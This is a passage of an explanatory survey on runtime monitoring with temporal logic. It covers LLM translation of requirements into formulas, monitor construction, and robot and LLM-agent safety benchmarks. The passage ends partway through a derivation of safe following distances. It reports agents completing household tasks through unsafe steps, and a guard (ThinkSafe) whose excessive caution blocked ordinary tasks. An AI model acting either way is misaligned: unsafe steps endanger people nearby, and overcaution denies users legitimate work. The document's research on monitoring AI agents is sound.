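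Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six newer models on 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. At least one of the five attempts was correct for 87% to 93% of the requirements, depending on the model, but that helps only if someone can tell which attempt is correct.

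Only 17% of attempts succeeded on the hardest requirement, which permits a manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong answer was "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted". When one of the conditions does hold, the "if" part is false and the formula is true whether or not the system permits the override, so the exception is not enforced. Enforcing it requires the converse, "if the override is permitted, neither condition holds".

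Rules from court decisions are harder to formalize. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules that German courts had derived about solid white lines into Prolog. The best of three methods had the model describe the traffic scene before writing any code, and it got 15 rules right. Prolog has no built-in operators for time, and rules such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to become permanent prohibitions. The model also produced tests such as safe_distance without defining what distance was safe.

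A formula that looks right can still fail when it has to work with a particular machine. *GinSign* (2025) tested an earlier translator, Lang2LTL, which arranged the operators correctly in every case across three settings. But when each term also had to match the right signal or object in the system, accuracy fell to 74% for traffic lights, 59% for search and rescue, and 39% for a warehouse. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) found that 94% of its own translator's formulas were grammatically valid but only 28% had the intended meaning. Signal temporal logic adds more chances for error because the translator also has to get units and numerical thresholds right, as *ReasonSTL* (2026) notes.

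Newer models outperform the ones in these tests, so current success rates may well be higher. But even a better model can't look up a threshold that no legislator or court has set. A formula can also be grammatically correct and still wrong, so someone has to compare its verdicts with the intended ones, for example on short traces like the one above.

Another option is to have people write the formulas and use the language model only to propose actions. In *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a language model proposes a ranked list of driving actions, such as stopping or changing lanes. Each action has a prewritten formula, which the software combines with formalised traffic rules to check whether the car can carry out the action safely and legally over the next few seconds. The car takes the first action that passes, or follows a fail-safe plan if none does. The check can catch a bad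 proposal from the model, but not a mistake in the rules that people wrote.

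## How does a monitor remember enough without storing everything?

A monitor can check a rule about the past without storing every observation. Software turns the rule into a small program that uses each observation to update a few stored values, then discards it. If the rule refers only to the past and has no time limits, the program needs to store just one bit for each temporal operator.

### One stored bit per operator

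"Once A" is true if A holds now or if "once A" was already true one step ago, so the monitor never has to search the history:

once A (now) = A (now) or once A (one step ago)

"Since" needs a slightly longer update:

A since B (now) = B (now) or [ A (now) and A since B (one step ago) ]

The stored bit is the result from the previous step, and it starts as false. For "historically A", the monitor uses "and" instead of "or", and the bit starts as true. For "previously A", the monitor stores the value of A itself.

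Leaving aside the three-second limit for now, the stricter cut-in exemption applies while the gap has been too short ever since a cut-in began.

| Step | Does a cut-in begin? | Gap too short? | Stored bit | Exempt? (stored for the next step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | False | False |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | False | True |
| 2 | No | Yes | True | **True** |
| 3 | No | No | True | False |
| 4 | No | Yes | False | **False** |

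The observations at steps 2 and 4 are the same, but the exemption has lapsed by step 4 because the driver recovered the gap at step 3 and then lost it again.

Havelund and Roşu's *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* describes a NASA tool that writes such programs automatically. It numbers the parts of a formula so that the program evaluates each part after the smaller parts inside it. One example requires that whenever *p* becomes true, *q* has been true at some point and "*r* or *s*" has not switched from true to false since then. This formula has nine parts but only three temporal operators, and the finished monitor keeps three bits. The monitor spends most of its running time testing the basic facts *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, so the tool also looks for an order of tests that lets the program skip some of them.

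### Why a time limit needs a counter

With the three-second limit restored, one bit is too little, because it can stay true after the exemption has run out. The monitor can keep a count instead:

steps since A = 0 if A holds now, otherwise the previous count + 1

To check "once A within the last *k* steps", a monitor can count the steps since the latest A. The condition is true while the count is at most *k*. The count can stop at *k* + 1, which means "too long ago or never", so a limit of three steps needs only five values (0 to 4), which fit in three bits. If steps arrive at irregular times, the monitor stores the time of the latest A and compares it with a clock.

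A single count is enough when only the latest A matters. Older ones matter too if the interval ends before the present. Suppose a robot may press two parts together only if it applied glue between 60 and 90 seconds ago, and it applies glue at 0 and 50 seconds. At 70 seconds, the rule permits pressing because of the first application, but a monitor that stored only the latest would refuse because that glue is 20 seconds old.

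*Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019) describes a monitor that marks future times. For the two applications of glue, it marks the intervals from 60 to 90 and from 110 to 140 seconds, and later checks whether the current time is marked. Overlapping intervals merge, so half a minute of continuous gluing is stored as one interval. The amount of storage still varies with the input, as *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) points out, whereas an operator without a time limit always needs the same amount.

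A simpler method is to keep every event inside the time window. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) shows that this takes bounded memory if the number of events per second is bounded. At 20 events per second, a 90-second window holds 1,800 events. Computing robustness values takes a similar amount of memory because the monitor has to keep measurements. According to *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015), the memory needed for several classes of formula grows in proportion to the number of samples in the formula's longest time window.

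### Translating a formula into an automaton

The one-line updates work because they use only information that is already known. A rule with "until" or "eventually" depends on later steps, so its monitor has to track what must still happen. An automaton can record this in its internal state.

*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) outlines the standard translation for finite traces. Software first builds a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible moves for the same input and accepts a trace if at least one sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. The software then removes the choice between moves by building a new automaton. Each of its states is the set of states the old one could be in, so every input leads to exactly one next state. If the old automaton has *N* states, the new one can have up to 2<sup>*N*</sup>.

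The nondeterministic automaton can itself be exponentially larger than the formula, so in the worst case the final automaton is doubly exponential in the formula's size. According to *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025), the growth is at most a single exponential for formulas that use only past operators, although the two kinds of formula can express the same rules. The automaton for a past formula only has to record which parts of the formula are true after the steps so far, much as the stored bits do. Twenty bits have more than a million possible settings, and an automaton written out in full may need a state for each. A program that updates the bits directly does not have to list them.

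### A dropped bottle

Many useful rules have tiny automata. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, translate safety rules for simulated robots into automata that read 20 steps per second. One rule requires a robot that grasps an object to keep the grasp stable until it releases the object:

G( grasped ⟹ (stable U released) )

The automaton has three states, called Ready, Waiting and Violated. It stays in Ready while the robot holds nothing. A stable grasp moves it to Waiting, and a release moves it back to Ready. If the grasp stops being stable before a release, the automaton moves to Violated and stays there. In the invented trace below, a robot moves a bottle once and then drops it.

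| Step | What happens | Grasped? | Stable? | Released? | State after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gripper approaches the bottle | No | No | No | **Ready** |
| 1 | It closes on the bottle | Yes | Yes | No | Waiting |
| 2 | It lifts the bottle | Yes | Yes | No | Waiting |
| 3 | It sets the bottle down and lets go | No | No | Yes | Ready |
| 4 | It picks the bottle up again | Yes | Yes | No | Waiting |
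| 5 | The bottle falls out | No | No | No | **Violated** |

The three facts are the same at steps 0 and 5. The automaton reaches different verdicts because it was in Ready before step 0 and in Waiting before step 5.

Only Ready is an accepting state. If the recording had stopped at step 2, with the bottle firmly in the gripper, the monitor would have reported a violation because the gripper hadn't released the bottle. Huang and colleagues avoid this in the version they run, which also accepts a grasp that stays stable until the recording ends.

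### Violated, satisfied or not yet known

A monitor usually has to judge a run before it has ended. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three possible verdicts on the steps so far:

- **Violated:** no continuation can satisfy the rule.
- **Satisfied:** every continuation satisfies it.
- **Not yet known:** some continuations satisfy it and others break it.

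In C++ programs, for example, starting a parallel thread before the program has finished initialising can cause errors. The rule is "no thread starts until initialisation is complete". If a thread starts first, the monitor's verdict is "violated". If initialisation finishes first, the verdict is "satisfied", whatever happens afterwards. Before either event, the verdict is "not yet known".

To compute the verdict, Bauer and colleagues build one automaton for the rule and another for its negation. As steps arrive, the monitor tracks which states each automaton could be in and whether an acceptable run is still possible from any of them. The rule is violated if its own automaton has no such state left, and satisfied if the negation's automaton has none.

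Some verdicts are out of reach for certain rules, however long the monitor watches.

| Rule | Can the verdict become "violated"? | Can it become "satisfied"? |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | Yes | No |
| Eventually A | No | Yes |
| A until B | Yes | Yes |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | No | No |

A monitor can never refute the last rule while the system is running, because an answer might still come, and it can't confirm the rule either, because a later request might go unanswered. Bauer and colleagues call a run so far an "ugly prefix" if no continuation can produce a firm verdict, and they call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. All safety properties are monitorable, but their monitors can usually report only "violated" or "not yet known", so a long run without an alarm doesn't confirm that the rule holds.

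One of the robot rules has the same form as the last row: every object the robot releases must eventually settle. On a finite recording, this rule can fail only at the last step, which leaves no time to see whether the robot recovers. Huang and colleagues therefore added a deadline of 100 steps, or five seconds, and counted the rule as broken if the object had not settled by then. They rejected a longer deadline partly because 22% of the slowest cases never settled before the recording ended.

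### Starting again after a violation

Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification* that a firm verdict is permanent. This is logically right but not very informative. After step 5, the automaton would stay in Violated whether the robot picked up the bottle and put it down gently or dropped it five more times.

Huang and colleagues therefore pair each rule with a recovery condition. When the automaton reaches Violated, the software records the violation and checks the recovery condition until it holds, then returns the automaton to Ready. For a dropped object, the condition is that the object has left the gripper or the robot has grasped it again, so a second drop counts as a second violation. For an object slipping in the gripper, the condition is that the object moves with the gripper again or the robot no longer holds it. The violation lasts from when the automaton reaches Violated until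 the recovery condition holds.

The recovery condition determines which records the monitor may clear. When a robot starts to place an object in unsafe conditions, Huang and colleagues wait to re-arm the monitor until the object settles, the deadline passes or the robot grasps the object again. Re-arming at the end of the attempt would be too early, because the signal for that comes about one step after the attempt starts. Some records should not be cleared during a run. Once a robot has touched raw food for long enough, it counts as contaminated until the run ends, because the simulator has no way to clean it. Clearing that record when the robot let go of the food would treat a contaminated robot as clean.

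Monitors for past formulas can avoid the problem by giving a new verdict at every step. Havelund and Roşu's program prints a warning whenever the formula is false and carries on. With the original cut-in rule, it would start printing warnings when the exemption ran out and stop printing them once the driver had recovered the gap.

### Size, speed and delay

Bauer and colleagues cite a proof that the double exponential is unavoidable for some formulas if the monitor has to be a single deterministic automaton. Their software avoids the second exponential by keeping the automata nondeterministic and updating the set of possible states as the system runs. This saves memory but adds work at each step.

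Most of the computation happens before the system starts. In the experiments of *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024), the time to build a monitor grew exponentially with the size of the formula, but the time to process one event stayed constant. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) measured an average of 2 microseconds per event on a set of civil scenarios and about two and a half times as much on simulated missions. In its tests on medical evacuation missions, a monitor whose rule did not mention time found five of six violations. It missed a breach of the "golden hour" deadline, in which all the clearances were present but too much time had passed.

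The wait for a verdict can matter more than computing time. Bauer and colleagues' monitor reports a violation as soon as no continuation could satisfy the rule, but if the rule has a deadline, that may not happen until the deadline expires. Nested time limits add up. If every alarm must be followed within two seconds by a three-second stop, the final robustness value may not be known until five seconds after the alarm. Filters against false alarms add more delay; for example, Huang and colleagues' monitor reports a forbidden contact only at its 21st consecutive step, a second after it begins.

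Sometimes the delay in detecting a fault has no upper limit. Bollig describes a system with a fault that the monitor can't observe directly. Every faulty run eventually produces a visible sign that reveals it, but the sign can take arbitrarily long to appear.

### Lost, late and disordered inputs

All these methods assume that the monitor receives an accurate record of what happened. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) note in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that lost telemetry from drones can cause false readings. They develop a logic for working out which rules are unaffected by each of four kinds of damage to the trace, and when a verdict on the received trace is also right for the real one.

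| Damage | What the monitor receives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Read, send | Violated |
| A step repeated | Read, read, send | Violated |
| A step lost | Send | Not yet known |
| Two steps swapped | Send, read | Not yet known |
| A step corrupted | Other, send | Not yet known |

Applying the update for "once" twice to the same input gives the same bit, so repetition does no harm here. But repeating an update would advance a step counter twice, which could end a timed exemption too early.

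Losing steps can hide a violation of this rule but can't create one, because removing steps from a permitted run never puts a message after a file read. A "violated" verdict therefore remains trustworthy on a channel that loses steps, but a missing alarm is weak evidence that the run was permitted. For a rule that requires a login before each use of a resource, a lost login can cause a false alarm and a lost use can hide a violation. Swapped steps can cause both kinds of error under the file rule, because a harmless "send, read" may arrive as "read, send", or the reverse. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) also stresses that disorder alone can change verdicts even when no component fails.

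A monitor can withhold its verdict when the order of events is uncertain. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) allows a firm verdict only if it holds for every real trace that could have produced the observations. Suppose a file read arrives at 1.0 seconds and a message at 1.3 seconds. If delays range from 0 to 0.5 seconds, the message may have come first, so the verdict stays at "not yet known". If delays always lie between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, the read happened by 0.6 seconds and the message no earlier than 0.8, so the message came second and the rule is violated. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, also use three verdicts to handle late and lost messages. Their prototype processed hundreds of events per second.

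### When the facts come from a camera

Perception errors are harder to handle because they affect the facts themselves. Suppose a camera system wrongly reports an unstable grasp in one step out of 1,000, independently each time. At 20 steps per second, a robot that holds an object for a minute goes through 1,200 steps, and the chance of at least one false report is

1 − 0.999<sup>1,200</sup> ≈ 70%

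A single error puts the grasp automaton in the Violated state, so without a filter or a recovery condition, most one-minute grasps would end with a false verdict.

Huang and colleagues accept a change in several of their signals only after it has lasted five steps, or a quarter of a second. In their recordings of object stability, noise lasted one or two steps and genuine stability at least seven, so a five-step threshold separated the two. A filter like this removes brief flickers, but if something blocks a camera for a second, the wrong reading lasts 20 steps and passes through.

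A human check of the monitor's verdicts on recorded human demonstrations confirmed all 81 violations it had found and all 19 sampled passes. This is good evidence that the monitor rarely raises false alarms, but weaker evidence that it rarely misses violations. The monitor also had exact positions and contacts from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for measuring how perception errors affect the verdicts.

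Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, try to avoid converting images into yes-or-no facts, because the extra learned components this requires are often slow and brittle. Their monitor compares embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents an image. A basic test measures how close the current embedding is to that of a reference image, such as one of a correctly placed object, and the usual temporal operators combine the results. The monitor's verdicts closely matched the true ones in several simulated manipulation tasks. The method still depends on the network, so the monitor can't distinguish a damp paper towel from a dry one if their embeddings are nearly the same.

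A monitor can also store its uncertainty. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a review, describes logics whose basic statements are about probabilities, such as how likely a robot is to be near a landmark. The monitor then stores a belief state, like that of the robot waiting for an empty room.

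## How often do robots finish a task by unsafe steps?

Monitors like these let researchers count how often a robot reaches the right result in an unsafe way. In simulated homes, between 6% and about 80% of successful runs broke a safety rule, depending on the robot's software, the tasks and the rules. The most detailed count comes from SafeManip, the benchmark for which Huang and colleagues built their grasp automaton. Other studies have tested whether giving household robots a record of the past makes them safer.

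### Seven policies and eight kinds of hazard

Huang and colleagues tested seven robot policies, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Five attempted 50 kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa365 simulator, and all seven attempted 40 simpler tabletop tasks in the LIBERO simulator. Each policy attempted each of its tasks 50 times, for a total of 26,500 runs. The monitor applied 20 rules in eight categories, based partly on US guidance on workplace safety and food hygiene.

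| Category | Example of a violation | What the monitor has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Collision and contact | The arm keeps pressing against a cupboard | How long the contact has lasted |
| Grasp stability | A bottle slips out of the gripper | That a grasp is in progress |
| Release stability | A cup rolls away after the robot lets go | When the robot let go |
| Cross-contamination | The robot touches raw meat, then a clean bowl | The earlier contact with the meat |
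| Action onset | The robot starts to put a pan on an occupied burner | Nothing about earlier hazards |
| Mechanism | A door hits an obstacle and the robot keeps pushing | When the door hit it |
| Containment | Food lands beside the bowl and stays there | When the transfer began |
| Enclosure and access | The robot lets go of a plate halfway into a cupboard | That the plate has started to enter |

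Of the eight rule categories, two depend least on the past. The contact rule needs only a timer, and the action-onset rules test the conditions at the moment an action starts. When Huang and colleagues compared three versions of one policy, these two categories made up 88% of the occasions on which a rule applied. A score that pools all eight categories therefore depends more on hazards that a single-step check with a timer could catch than on long-delayed ones.

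### Why divide by the number of occasions?

A raw count of violations favours robots that do very little. Suppose one robot goes through 100 occasions on which a rule applies and breaks the rule 5 times, while another gets stuck after 10 occasions and breaks it once. The second robot has fewer violations, but its risk on each occasion is twice as high. Huang and colleagues therefore report

risk per occasion = number of violations ÷ number of occasions on which a rule applied

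An occasion starts when something brings a rule into force, such as the start of a grasp or the release of an object.

A related benchmark, *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shows how much inactivity can distort the results. It monitored more than 23,000 runs on 200 simulated household tasks. Before a policy called π0.5 was trained on these tasks, it touched the relevant objects in only 41% of runs and broke a safety rule in 54% of those, or about 22% of all runs. The other 78% looked safe, mostly because the policy had not touched the objects. After training on demonstrations that completed the tasks without breaking a rule, it touched the objects in 84% of runs and broke a rule in 21% of those, or about 18% of all runs. The overall share of unsafe runs fell only slightly, although the risk when the robot touched the objects more than halved.

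### Were the more successful policies safer?

Among the seven policies tested on LIBERO, those that completed more tasks also had a lower risk per occasion, with a correlation of −0.99. One policy, OpenVLA, may be an outlier that accounts for much of this correlation, since it had the most frequent and the longest collisions.

On RoboCasa365, the correlation was +0.66, so the more successful policies tended to be riskier. But with only five policies, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The result is good evidence against assuming that more successful policies are safer on complex tasks, but only weak evidence that success makes robots more dangerous.

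Huang and colleagues argue that the RoboCasa365 pattern can't be a side effect of capable robots doing more, because they divided by the number of occasions. But the division may introduce its own bias. Less successful policies went through more occasions per run, because they retried grasps and bumped into things, but they reached fewer different rules. If many of those extra occasions were harmless, they would make an unsuccessful policy look safer. Under a simpler measure, the share of runs with any violation, the correlation on RoboCasa365 was only +0.40.

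The training comparison is a cleaner test because its three versions share the same policy design and differ only in training data. They completed between 17.8% and 54.7% of the RoboCasa365 tasks, but their risk per occasion stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. Training did change which mistakes the robot made. The risk of an unstable grasp fell from 0.044 to 0.025, while the risk of a failed transfer, such as food missing the bowl, rose from 0.038 to 0.082. The best version still broke at least one rule in 35.5% of its runs.

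Across the five policies on RoboCasa365, 29% to 42% of runs contained a violation. In runs where a robot broke the contact rule, it did so about three to four and a half times on average. Because violations cluster, the formula for independent risks would overstate the share of runs that contain one.

### Long tasks and served plates

Longer tasks carried a higher risk of a violation on each occasion when one could occur. Averaged over the policies on RoboCasa365, this risk rose from about 0.03 on the shortest tasks to about 0.075 on long ones, and the share of runs with a violation rose from 12% to 60%. Longer tasks offer more occasions for a violation, but that alone would not raise the risk on each one. Violations did not take up a larger share of the run on long tasks. LIBERO has no tasks of this length, so the trend comes from one simulator, and long tasks may also involve more difficult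 movements.

The risk per occasion was 1.7 to 7 times as high in failed runs as in successful ones, so leaving out the failures lowers the average risk for most kinds of task. Plating and serving food was an exception, with a risk of about 0.10 in successful runs and about 0.06 across all runs. Huang and colleagues conclude that robots completed the task through unsafe contact that broke the rules. A test of the final state would count all of these runs as successes.

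### The contamination figures

Some of the risk in food tasks may come from how the tasks were written. Many RoboCasa365 tasks begin with raw food touching boards, plates or counters. A robot that follows the instruction correctly becomes contaminated when it touches these surfaces, and it has no way to wash.

The resulting risk per occasion was between 1.15 and 1.96. It can exceed 1 because one contact with raw food starts one occasion, during which the robot can break the rule repeatedly. Huang and colleagues treat these figures as a property of the benchmark and compare the policies on the other categories. They also kept hygiene out of the action-onset rules so that one scripted contact would not count twice.

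The plating result needs the same caution. Huang and colleagues define their pooled scores as totals over all the rules, which would include the contamination rule. A robot that finishes a plating task is more likely to have touched both the food and a clean plate than one that stopped early, so scripted contamination could explain part of the higher risk in successful runs. A plating score without the contamination rule would show how much.

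### How far can the counts be trusted?

The monitor also checked recordings of people operating the simulated robots. On RoboCasa365, it found violations in 0.73% of the rule checks on these human demonstrations and 6.6% of those on the policies. On LIBERO, the figures were 0.10% for the demonstrations and 0.8% for the policies. A skilled operator could therefore have avoided most of the policies' violations, and the monitor was not simply flagging every run. However, the demonstrations were all successful, so they are a favourable sample of human performance.

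Huang and colleagues also varied seven of the thresholds in their rules. Six had no effect on any verdict in the human recordings. The seventh set how long an unwanted contact could last before it counted. They chose a limit of 20 steps, or one second, and at that limit or below, the monitor agreed with the human reviewer on every case. At 40 steps, agreement fell to 75%.

In a small side experiment, adding a long list of safety rules to the prompt reduced one robot policy's share of unsafe runs only from 71.8% to 65.1%, while its success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%. The same version succeeded more often and broke fewer rules at baseline in the training comparison, so these figures are useful mainly for showing the change within this experiment.

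### Planning household chores

Other studies test the robot's planning rather than its arm movements. The agent is a language model, often one that can also read images, and it chooses from ready-made actions such as "open" and "place on top". *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests such agents in 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. For each risk, it checks whether a condition holds before or after a particular action. For example, if the agent puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes the plate, the final scene looks fine, but the check before the apple is placed detects that the plate was dirty.

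GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. It met 81.5% of the conditions that applied after an action, such as turning the stove off, but only 16.7% of the conditions that applied before an action. Memory is unlikely to be the main reason for this gap, because the agent received a list of its earlier actions at every step. The list showed that it had turned on the stove, but it had to notice the stain in an image. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o exactly which conditions to meet, it completed 67.5% of the tasks safely.

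Prompting the models to think about risks before planning had mixed effects. GPT-4o met more of the safety conditions, but its success rate dropped to 53.8% and its safe success rate stayed at 33.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell by less than four percentage points, while its safe success rate rose from 42.5% to 52.5%.

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used temporal logic to check agents at three stages: whether they understood a rule, whether their plan obeyed it, and whether their simulated actions did. Some rules forbid a state at any time, such as a hot oven next to paper. Others concern order, such as "if the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off". The rules about order were easier to translate into logic. GPT-5 got 99.3% of them right, compared with 36.7% of the rules about forbidden states, many of which apply only under some condition.

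The agents did much worse at acting than at planning. GPT-5.5's plans were both successful and safe 86.9% of the time, but only 51.7% of its simulated runs were. Zhan and colleagues attribute the drop to details that a plan leaves out, such as the exact spot where the robot puts a phone down. The two tests used different simulators and tasks, so harder tasks may explain some of the drop.

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used the IS-Bench scenarios to test more recent models. In that study, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 88.0% of tasks, ten percentage points more than GPT-4o, but it completed fewer tasks safely than GPT-4o did. The last column of the table shows the share of completed tasks that involved a violation.

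| Study | Agent | Tasks completed | Completed safely | Unsafe share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 58% |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 46% |
| Sima and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 28.0% | 64% |
| Sima and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.0% | 25.8% | 71% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 67.8% | 51.7% | 24% |
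| Zhan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.2% | 41.2% | 32% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 11.1% | 80% |
| Peng and colleagues | Several robot policies | – | – | 6–21% |

The rows from different studies can't be ranked against each other, because each study chose its own tasks and rules. Robots will complete more tasks by unsafe steps in a benchmark that plants two or three hazards in every scene than in an ordinary kitchen.

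### What a record of the past added

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard that watches a household agent and keeps a list of its recent steps. A language model reads the instruction and derives three kinds of rule from it:

- **Prerequisite:** take the fork out of the microwave before switching it on.
- **Obligation:** turn the stove off within a set number of steps after turning it on.
- **Adjacency:** follow one action immediately with another.

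A camera can show that a stove is on, but the guard needs the list to determine how many steps ago the agent turned it on. If a rule is broken, the guard inserts the missing action into the plan, and the agent continues.

On long tasks with such rules, the share of safe plans rose from 10% without a guard to 36.7% with *RoboSafe*, averaged over three agents. With ThinkSafe, a guard that judges actions one at a time, the share was only 6%. Every score for a single agent is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that each agent was tested on about 50 tasks. The gap between the two guards may overstate the benefit of memory, because many of ThinkSafe's failures on long tasks may have come from excessive caution. Agents using ThinkSafe completed only 24% of ordinary safe tasks, compared with 89% with *RoboSafe*.

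*RoboSafe* doesn't report a test of its guard without the list of past steps. Its ablation tests, which change one part of a system to see what that part contributes, varied only the language model and a setting for how the guard retrieves earlier examples. They therefore don't separate the benefit of the list from the benefit of inserting the missing action.

Zhan and colleagues compared feedback on an agent's simulated attempts from a temporal-logic checker, which identified the exact violation, with feedback from a language model acting as judge. With up to three rounds of feedback, the checker raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points and the judge by 5.2. The judge had missed or misidentified the problem in nearly 83% of unsafe runs. These results are good evidence for exact rules, but they don't isolate the effect of memory, because both agents received feedback on what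 they had done. The method also requires a trial run in simulation, because the agent learns about the hazard from an attempt that has gone wrong.

Sima and colleagues come closest to a direct test of memory. Their agent keeps a record of objects, their condition and their relative positions. After each action it updates only the entries near the objects involved, so a running tap stays in the record when it goes out of view. The system checks the record and the next intended action against written rules, and when one applies, the agent receives advice on how and when to deal with the hazard.

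In this design, a running tap is a hazard in the present state, so checking the current record is enough to find it. The record is another example of state augmentation. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

| Version | Completed safely | "Before" conditions met | "After" conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 18.4% | 17.2% | 46.2% |
| Record of the scene, without rules or advice | 28.0% | 19.2% | 57.5% |
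| Rules, without advice | 28.1% | 35.6% | 55.4% |
| Full system, but with the record rebuilt from scratch at every step | 40.0% | 45.2% | 72.3% |
| Full system | 48.7% | 46.8% | 89.4% |

Rebuilding the record at every step lowered scores by 17 points on conditions that applied after an action, but by less than two on those that applied before one, as expected if the system had lost information about things out of view. Sima and colleagues give a second reason, that describing the whole scene afresh each time led to more mistakes. The 8.7-point fall in safe success therefore reflects both lost information and mistakes in describing the scene.

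The memory record alone raised safe success by about 10 percentage points, compared with 30 for the full system. Some of the gain may come from the model that maintained the record, which had four times as many parameters as the planner. But the system also raised safe success from 25.2% to 58.7% when that larger model did the planning itself, so help from a larger model can't explain the whole gain.

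Advice about timing mattered because an agent can deal with a hazard too early. With the first version of the advice, the agent tended to turn off the tap before filling the cup, and it completed fewer tasks than without advice. Sima and colleagues let the system revise its advice over 60 training runs and tested it on 90 others. Safe success rose from 20.0% to 42.2%, and task success recovered.

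In Huang and colleagues' test, RLDX-1 had the largest share of runs on RoboCasa365 that were both safe and successful. It was the only one of the seven policies with a built-in memory, which may have helped. But it also differed from the others in design and trained for more steps than at least three of them, so attributing its lead to memory would require comparing it with a version that has no memory.

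### From simulated kitchens to real arms

Almost all of these figures come from simulation, where the monitor has exact information that a real robot would have to estimate. Lu and colleagues also point out that nobody else is active in their simulated homes. A person who reaches across the worktop or moves a pan would add hazards that their scenarios can't contain.

The researchers also chose the rules themselves. A contact limit of one second may be reasonable for an arm that brushes a cupboard but far too long for a knife that touches a hand. The counts don't measure severity, so a scraped door and a broken glass may each add one violation.

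Physical trials are scarce. Peng and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier safety benchmarks and found full or partial tests on real robots in only three. Most existing tests are demonstrations. *RoboSafe* stopped a small arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden cube on a figure lying below, but both hazards were apparent from the present scene. Zhan and colleagues had a larger arm heat vegetables in a microwave that already contained an aluminium can, and only one of the two plans removed the can first. This hazard, a microwave running with metal inside, is also a condition on the present state.

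Peng and colleagues also applied their simulation's rules, including rules about the order of steps, to a physical arm. The failures from the simulation also occurred on the arm, but the results agreed only in part, and the real scenes were approximate copies of the simulated ones. A high violation rate in simulation is therefore a reason to test a real robot on the same task, but it doesn't predict how often that robot will fail.

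## How can a system act before the hazard becomes unavoidable?

The monitors that counted the robots' violations reported each one only after it had begun. To prevent a violation, a check must also confirm that the system will still have a safe way to continue after the proposed action. A record of the past can't confirm this on its own, because a collision can become unavoidable well before it happens.

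### The last moment to brake

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, about 45 mph, towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it at 7 m/s². Braking from speed *v* at rate *b* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*b*), so the car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 7) = 10 + 28.6 = 38.6 metres

Suppose a check intervenes only if the car would touch the obstacle within the next 0.1 seconds. The car covers 2 metres in that time, so the check passes until the car is 2 metres from the obstacle. By then, the car is 1.8 seconds past its point of no return.

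| Distance left when the system orders braking | Contact within 0.1 s? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | No | Stops 1.4 m short |
| 30 m | No | Hits at 11 m/s |
| 20 m | No | Hits at 16 m/s |
| 10 m | No | Hits at 20 m/s |
| 2 m | Yes | Hits at 20 m/s |

A longer fixed look-ahead helps only at some speeds. At 20 m/s, a two-second check would intervene at 40 metres, just in time. At 30 m/s, it would intervene at 60 metres, but the car would need 79 to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 10 m/s, it would intervene 8 metres too early.

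A better check compares the distance left with the distance the car needs to stop. It is still a single-step check because it uses only the current distance and speed. It needs no memory as long as a sensor measures the speed directly.

### A safe distance behind a moving car

If the obstacle is another moving car, it also moves forward while it stops. When both cars travel at 20 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s², each travels 28.6 metres while braking, so the car behind needs a gap of only 10 metres, the distance it travels before it starts to brake.

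The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules from Mobileye, follows from the same subtraction with more cautious assumptions. The car behind may accelerate at a rate *a* during its response time ρ, and then brakes only at a comfortable rate *b*<sub>min</sub>. The car ahead brakes at an emergency rate *b*<sub>max</sub>. If the car behind starts at speed *v*<sub>r</sub> and the car ahead at *v*<sub>f</sub>, the distances are:

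- Car behind, before braking: *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ²
- Car behind, while braking: (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ)² ÷ 2*b*<sub>min</sub>
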